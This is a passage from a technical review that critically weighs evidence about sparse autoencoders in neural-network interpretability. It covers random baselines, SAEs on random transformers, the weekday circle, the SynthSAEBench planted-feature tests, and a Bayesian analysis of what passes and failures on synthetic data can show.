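In 2022, Conjecture used agreement between SAEs as a sign of recovery. Song and colleagues propose a more precise measure of agreement, the MCC between dictionaries from two training runs that differ only in random seed.

A short calculation shows how agreement relates to recovery. Let d be a true direction, and suppose each run learns a latent with cosine similarity c to it:

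w₁ = c d + √(1 − c²) e₁

w₂ = c d + √(1 − c²) e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the directions of the two errors, both perpendicular to d and of length one. The cosine similarity between the two latents is

w₁ · w₂ = c² + (1 − c²)(e₁ · e₂)

If the errors are unrelated, e₁ · e₂ is close to zero and agreement is about c². A recovery of 0.9 then gives an agreement of about 0.81, so agreement understates recovery. If both runs make the same error, such as absorption, agreement is 1 whatever the value of c.

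Low agreement is therefore more informative than high agreement. If an SAE has room for every true feature, a latent that appears in one run but not another means that at least one of the runs missed a true feature or learned a false one. According to Chanin, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only about 30 percent of features recurred across runs.

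But SAEs on language models probably don't have room for every feature, so two runs could learn different features and both be correct. If two SAEs each learned 4,096 features picked at random from SynthSAEBench's 16,384, they would share a quarter of their features. This is close to 30 percent, but random selection can't be the whole explanation, because SAEs tend to learn the most common features first, which should make two runs overlap much more.

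### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach and asked how well an SAE can score if it is prevented from learning properly. They trained three handicapped versions of several types of SAE:

- In the **frozen decoder**, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
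- In the **frozen encoder**, the weights that determine which inputs excite a latent stay random, and only the thresholds and the directions learn.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing (k = 1) | Attribute editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
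| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated description, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing scores 0.5.

The paper's abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs, but it uses the best baseline for each score. It takes the probing figure from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

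The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, but it is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the probability of any latent being able to reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can still move much closer to that direction without reaching it. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a great deal.

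The results with tighter limits support this reading. The editing score fell from 0.728 with a minimum cosine of 0.8 to 0.712 with 0.9 and 0.681 with 0.95. A minimum of 0.95 still allows a lean of 0.31. When the directions couldn't move at all, the score dropped to about 0.55, so small movements account for most of the difference on this score.

Chanin's shuffling experiment helps explain the frozen decoder's good result on probing. Probing ignores the latents' directions, so freezing them can affect the score only indirectly, through what the encoder learns, and the encoder was free to learn when each latent should fire. The starting directions also carried some information, because they were drawn to match the covariance of real activations. With uniformly random directions, the probing score was 0.669. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for probing and description, and it did clearly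 worse on both.

A high baseline can also mean that a test has little range. On Llama-3-8B, the editing test barely separates a fully trained SAE from one that failed completely. The failed one, a frozen JumpReLU SAE, had an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that an SAE with nearly random directions works by choosing well from a very large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three baselines and compare the new SAE with them on each score. Clearly beating all three would be better evidence that the SAE had learned real features.

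### SAEs on random transformers

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token, and others had random ones. In a further control, a token's embedding changed every time the token appeared, so the embedding no longer identified the token.

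They scored 100 latents per SAE with a version of the automated description test. In many settings, trained and random transformers scored similarly, while the control with changing embeddings scored near chance. Random copies of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models got larger.

The SAEs didn't necessarily invent these features, because a random transformer's activations still carry information about the token it has just read. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe and may be a correct account of those activations. Heap and colleagues similarly say that SAEs might faithfully interpret the simple computation that a random network performs. The description score doesn't distinguish such latents from ones that reflect something the network learned.

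Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they looked at how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. In the random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues note that this measures abstractness only indirectly.

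To look for a cause, Heap and colleagues also generated vectors by Conjecture's recipe, confirmed that SAEs could recover the planted features, and passed the vectors through a small random network. The network changes the planted directions into an unknown form, so they measured how sparsely an SAE could reconstruct the output. The SAE could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely when the input was random noise with no planted features. A random network may therefore create some of the sparse structure that SAEs pick up, and a good sparse code does not prove that there were sparse features to find.

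In the chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, the trained network did much better than the random one. Heap and colleagues attribute this to differences in the data. Words are sparse and each has its own meaning, so an SAE can find something meaningful even in an untrained network. Useful chess concepts may not be sparse. The tests also differed, since the chess SAEs had to match specific facts about the board, while a latent on a language model only has to fit some description. Specific facts may be harder to match by accident, but the two studies don't separate this explanation from the one about data.

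### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Even on planted data, a match between a latent's direction and a feature's direction doesn't show that the latent responds to the feature or affects the network's output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this on a toy model of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. The model had 32 features and eight dimensions, and learned to represent 22 of the features and drop the rest.

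Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 features to its closest latent, ignoring sign. He then switched on one feature at a time, deleted its latent's activation, and compared the change in that feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs. He called a latent causally inert if it never fired when its feature was present.

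In the better SAE, with k = 4, each of the 22 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Deleting a feature's latent typically affected that feature over 100 times more than the others. But two of the 22 latents were inert, even though their cosine similarities were above 0.999.

Both arose because the toy model had stored some features in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues had found such models do. For example, features 1 and 8 had a cosine similarity of −0.9998. One latent pointed along feature 1 and fired whenever feature 1 was on. The score ignored sign, so the same latent also counted as the best match for feature 8. But its activation can't be negative, so it never fired for that feature.

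The result illustrates why the sign matters, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs than the word "inert" suggests. A score that kept the sign, like the one Korznikov and colleagues use, would not have counted either match. Any reconstruction of feature 8 must come from other latents, and Bal doesn't report which ones fired. If one of them points in the feature's direction, the SAE recovered the feature and the matching procedure chose the wrong latent.

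Bal also forced the shared latent to a negative value, which raised feature 8's output with little effect on the others. He concludes that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature but still useful for steering it. That is true in this case, but the encoder could never produce the value he used.

The paper's most dramatic figure, 77 percent, needs more caution. According to the abstract, up to 77 percent of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold in a worse SAE (k = 13) were causally inert. But that percentage is 17 of all 22 features, whether or not they passed, and Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed. In his earlier comparison, only about 11 percent of features passed in SAEs with this setting, which would be two or three of the 22.

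When he repeated the experiment with a training procedure designed to be deterministic, 18 features passed and three of their latents were inert. He treats the repeat as a robustness check, but the jump from two or three recovered features to 18, with nominally the same settings, suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the run.

Bal, an independent researcher, acknowledges that the figures come from small synthetic models and that the repeat used one seed per SAE. He also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. He had no true directions to compare with, so he estimated one for each concept from the difference between its positive and negative prompts and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, one of which had an inert latent.

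## What a pass or a failure on planted data can show

Researchers still rely on tests with planted features to compare methods because scores on language models are unreliable. How much they can learn from these tests depends on whether the results carry over to networks whose features nobody planted.

### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is useful because an SAE that can't find the features there can't be expected to succeed on a language model. SAEs are designed for activations that are sparse sums of directions. The benchmark supplies exactly that, whereas the assumption may hold only roughly in a language model.

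No SAE they trained recovered the planted features perfectly, even though every planted feature is a direction. They conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis". They use this argument to answer a common defence of SAEs, that when one does badly on a language model, the model may not really represent concepts as directions.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. The benchmark shows that SAEs would have trouble even if every feature were a direction, but it doesn't show that every real feature is one. An SAE could fail on a language model both because it has trouble finding directions and because some of the model's features aren't directions.

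The argument also holds only if the planted data is no harder than real data. Linear features make the task easier, but other design choices can make it harder.

One such choice is to use random directions. With N random features in D dimensions, a feature's cosine similarity to its closest neighbour is typically about

√(2 ln N / D)

This gives 0.16 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, close to the benchmark's actual 0.15. For ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions it gives only 0.10. (The SynthSAEBench paper omits the 2 from its formula, but its reported values fit the version with the 2.) So a method that fails on the benchmark because of interference might do better on a wide language model. Trained networks may also arrange their features to limit harmful overlaps, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues did.

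Scores also depend on how much each planted feature's strength varies. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased this variation, MCC rose for every type of SAE, although F1 fell. If strengths in real networks vary a lot, the standard benchmark makes directions harder to find than they are in practice.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark "a best-case scenario for SAEs", but they deliberately recommend narrow SAEs, which are prone to hedging. They want methods that recover features cleanly despite that handicap. This is a reasonable goal, but nobody knows how narrow SAEs on language models are compared with the true number of features. The two also acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the hierarchy to match a language model.

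A method can also fail on planted data because it was poorly tuned, even if its objective is sound. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted several JumpReLU settings to suit the synthetic data and changed the auxiliary loss for Matryoshka SAEs. Someone who ran both with the usual settings might have blamed the methods for poor results. Even after these changes, some latents at an L0 of 15 fired very rarely, which they took as a sign that training had settled in a poor local minimum.

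Taken literally, the lower-bound argument would also rule out too much. BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost none of the 3,200 features that Korznikov and colleagues packed into 100 dimensions, even though the features were perfectly linear. Few researchers would conclude from this that BatchTopK can't work on any language model. They would more naturally suspect that real features are less crowded.

A failure is most convincing when another method succeeds on the same data, the failing method was well tuned, and it keeps failing as the generator's settings change. SynthSAEBench meets some of these conditions. For example, supervised probes succeed on its data, which shows that the information is there to find.

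### The circularity objection

A sparse autoencoder's decoder builds vectors in the same way as the generator of the planted data, so a pass shows only that the autoencoder can find separate directions when the data contain little else. Treating a pass as evidence about language models assumes that their features are also sparse, linear and discrete, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

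This objection doesn't affect the lower-bound argument, which relies only on failures. But hidden assumptions have led researchers to misinterpret passes before, as results on the altered image datasets showed for β-VAEs. Something similar may be true of SAEs, depending on what real features are like.

### Weekdays on a circle

The best-known evidence that some features are not one-dimensional is the circle of weekdays, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Two numbers can describe any set of points in a plane, so they needed a way to tell one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that either vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or are never active together, like different breeds of dog. Real data rarely meet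 these conditions exactly, so they measure how close each set of points comes to meeting them.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each set arranged in order around a circle.

Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle that represents the days of the week, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this had almost as much effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation, which is good evidence that the models use the circle. But they found few such features, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed the rest.

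Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the spaces between the days mean anything. They moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle and found that the model's behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. They also looked for something that the gaps might represent:

- **Time of day.** Mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.
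- **Uncertainty.** When a sentence was undecided between two days, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the days.
- **Ordinary text.** Context shifted all seven days together. After subtracting this shared shift, Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters.

They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states arranged in a circle, but they don't call the circle spurious. They also caution that weekdays are a discrete concept, so a continuous one such as colour might behave differently.

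This partly supports the assumption that features are discrete, but random directions still don't imitate weekdays well. When seven points are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring points have a cosine similarity of 0.62 within its plane, about four times the typical similarity between closest neighbours in SynthSAEBench.

A recovery score also depends on what the experimenter counts as a feature. Suppose an SAE has to represent seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. With four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, the total activation averages 1.27. With one latent per point, the total is always 1, so an L1 penalty favours seven latents. This is perfect recovery if the experimenter planted seven features, but if the experimenter planted one circular feature, the SAE has split it into seven pieces.

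### Mixtures of landmarks in a vision model

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger departure from sparse directions. The researchers trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, a vision model that gives each patch of an image an activation vector. Some information, such as a patch's position, was dense instead of sparse. The SAE's directions were more similar to one another than random directions are, and some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions for opposite concepts, such as white and black shirts.

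Their alternative is the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which a vector is a sum of weighted averages:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and the weights in each active group i add up to 1

Each aᵢⱼ is a landmark. One group might contain animals and another colours, so a patch could be mostly "rabbit" in one group and mostly "brown" in the other. Unlike the strength of an ordinary feature, a weight has an upper limit, so making a patch more rabbit-like can move it only as far as the rabbit landmark. Attention gives some reason to expect this structure, because each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the model adds the heads' outputs.

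The similarity between the SAE's directions is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because an SAE can learn similar directions from perpendicular features. When a child's latent absorbs its parent's direction, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Fel and colleagues suggest that the similarity could also arise because an SAE puts more latents where the activations vary most.

They also found that the patches of a single image form a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after they removed information about position. This result doesn't depend on an SAE, so it is better evidence. But ordinary features whose strengths change gradually across an image might also produce a smooth set.

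### No single list of features

Unlike a planted test, a real network might not have one correct dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether SAEs find a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further.

One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE to it. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE lacked some information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent repeated information the smaller SAE already had. Both kinds of latent turned up in tests on GPT-2. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", while an SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar.

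Training a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents is one way to test whether those latents can be divided. In one experiment, this "meta-SAE" described each of 49,152 latents using about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out a lot.

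These results are a good reason not to treat SAE latents as a network's basic units. They are much weaker evidence that basic units don't exist, and Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether they do. Planted data have a correct list of features by construction, yet narrow SAEs trained on them also miss features, and wide ones combine them. We would therefore expect the same pattern on GPT-2 whether or not GPT-2 has such a list.

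### Generators for rival hypotheses

Planting other kinds of structure can answer the circularity objection. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest extending their generator to Minkowski representations, by letting sibling features share a fixed total instead of allowing only one to fire. They also suggest planting manifolds, which are curves or surfaces of activations, like a continuous version of the weekday circle. Researchers could then train SAEs on each kind of data and see which results most resemble those from language models.

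They propose this only as future work, but a small calculation shows how it could help. Suppose an SAE may use one latent per input and has its latents spread evenly around a circle:

| Planted data | Error with 7 latents | Error with 14 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Seven discrete points | 0 | 0 |
| A continuous circle | 6.4% of variance | 1.7% of variance |

The two hypotheses predict different effects of widening the SAE. Seven well-placed latents are enough for the discrete data, while on the continuous circle extra latents keep reducing the error, each covering a smaller arc.

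The comparison would be harder to interpret on a whole language model. Conjecture found no dead latents even in very large dictionaries, which could mean that the SAEs were dividing up manifolds or that the model had a huge number of discrete features. To be useful, the comparison needs a measurement on which the rival generators give different results.

Scoring would also have to change. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SAEs are hard to evaluate on manifolds, since there is no single direction to match. Minkowski data are also ambiguous, because if two groups are always active together, adding a vector to every landmark in one and subtracting it from every landmark in the other leaves the data unchanged. A fair score would not depend on such shifts, just as scores for ordinary dictionaries do not depend on the order of their entries.

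### Putting numbers on a pass and a failure

An example with invented numbers shows why a pass and a failure can carry such different weight. Suppose we think there is a 0.3 probability that a new objective works on real models. It takes a planted test that working objectives pass with probability 0.9 and other objectives pass with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it works after a pass is

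(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

After a failure it is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.28), or 0.10. A harder test, and an easy test on which poor tuning makes more of the working objectives fail, give different results:

| Test (all numbers invented) | Pass rate if it works | Pass rate if not | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
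| Hard | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Easy, with poor tuning | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The easy test fits the lower-bound argument. Nearly every objective that works passes it, so a failure is good evidence that an objective doesn't work, but a pass is only weak evidence that it does because many objectives that don't work also pass. The hard test is better for finding promising objectives, though half of those that work fail it. With poor tuning, neither a pass nor a failure changes the original probability of 0.3 by much.

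Circularity raises the pass rate of objectives that don't work, because an objective may suit the generator without suiting a language model. If 85% of the objectives that don't work passed the easy test, a pass would raise the probability that an objective works to only 0.31. Repeating the test on similar generators wouldn't help much, since an objective that suits one will probably suit the others.

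### Reproducing known results and predicting new ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on SynthSAEBench carries over to real SAEs because five results from language models also appear on the benchmark. They cite earlier work on language models for each result, so the benchmark reproduced known results rather than predicting new ones.

A correct prediction is usually stronger evidence that a generator is realistic than a match with a known result, because nobody could have adjusted the generator to fit the prediction or picked it from a longer list of comparisons after seeing which ones matched. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generator has an even chance of being realistic, and that a realistic one matches a given result with probability 0.9. If an unrealistic generator would match a known result with probability 0.8, because its designers knew what to aim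 for, a match raises the probability that the generator is realistic only to 0.53. If an unrealistic generator would make a correct prediction with probability 0.3, a confirmed prediction raises it to 0.75.

Timing alone isn't what matters. A known result would count just as much if the designers had fixed the generator without using it and reported every comparison they made. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't describe adjusting the generator to get their five matches, but they did choose a configuration "large-scale enough to elicit realistic SAE training dynamics". Some of the matches also have other likely explanations:

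| Result on SynthSAEBench | Status | Another reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs have better latents but reconstruct poorly | Reproduction | The data contain hierarchies, which these SAEs were designed for |
| Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents | Reproduction | A flexible search can reduce error without finding features |
| SAEs detect features less well than supervised probes | Reproduction | The probes train on the right answers |
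| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | Reproduction | Most detectors do this when they fire more often |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal | Reproduction | JumpReLU's settings were tuned for this data |
| Matching Pursuit SAEs explain more variance as features overlap more | New finding, shown on synthetic data | None needed yet, as there is no real result to match |

The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are the most informative of the five, because both show better reconstruction going with worse latents. But the corresponding language-model results rest on SAEBench scores, which often disagree with one another. In Chanin's audit, even the more informative measures agreed only moderately across SAEs as different as BatchTopK and Matryoshka (average rank correlation 0.44), and hardly at all across variants of one Matryoshka SAE (0.08). A planted-data result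 that matches an SAEBench ranking is therefore weaker evidence than one that matches a known fact about a language model. Korznikov and colleagues also got a different ranking on SynthSAEBench itself.

Researchers have already tested predictions from smaller planted models. Hedging, for example, appeared in a toy model first and in language models later. The toy model of absorption, by contrast, helped explain an effect that was already known. Conjecture's three signs of the right dictionary size were predictions that failed, and the failure was useful because it showed that something was wrong with the data or the training.

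Researchers could test the new finding about Matching Pursuit in a similar way. They can't set the amount of superposition in a language model, but they could compare models of different widths trained on the same text. If narrower models have more overlap between features, Matching Pursuit's lead in reconstruction should be larger in those models, and its latents should be worse relative to those of other SAEs. But narrower models may also learn fewer features, so a negative result would be hard to interpret.
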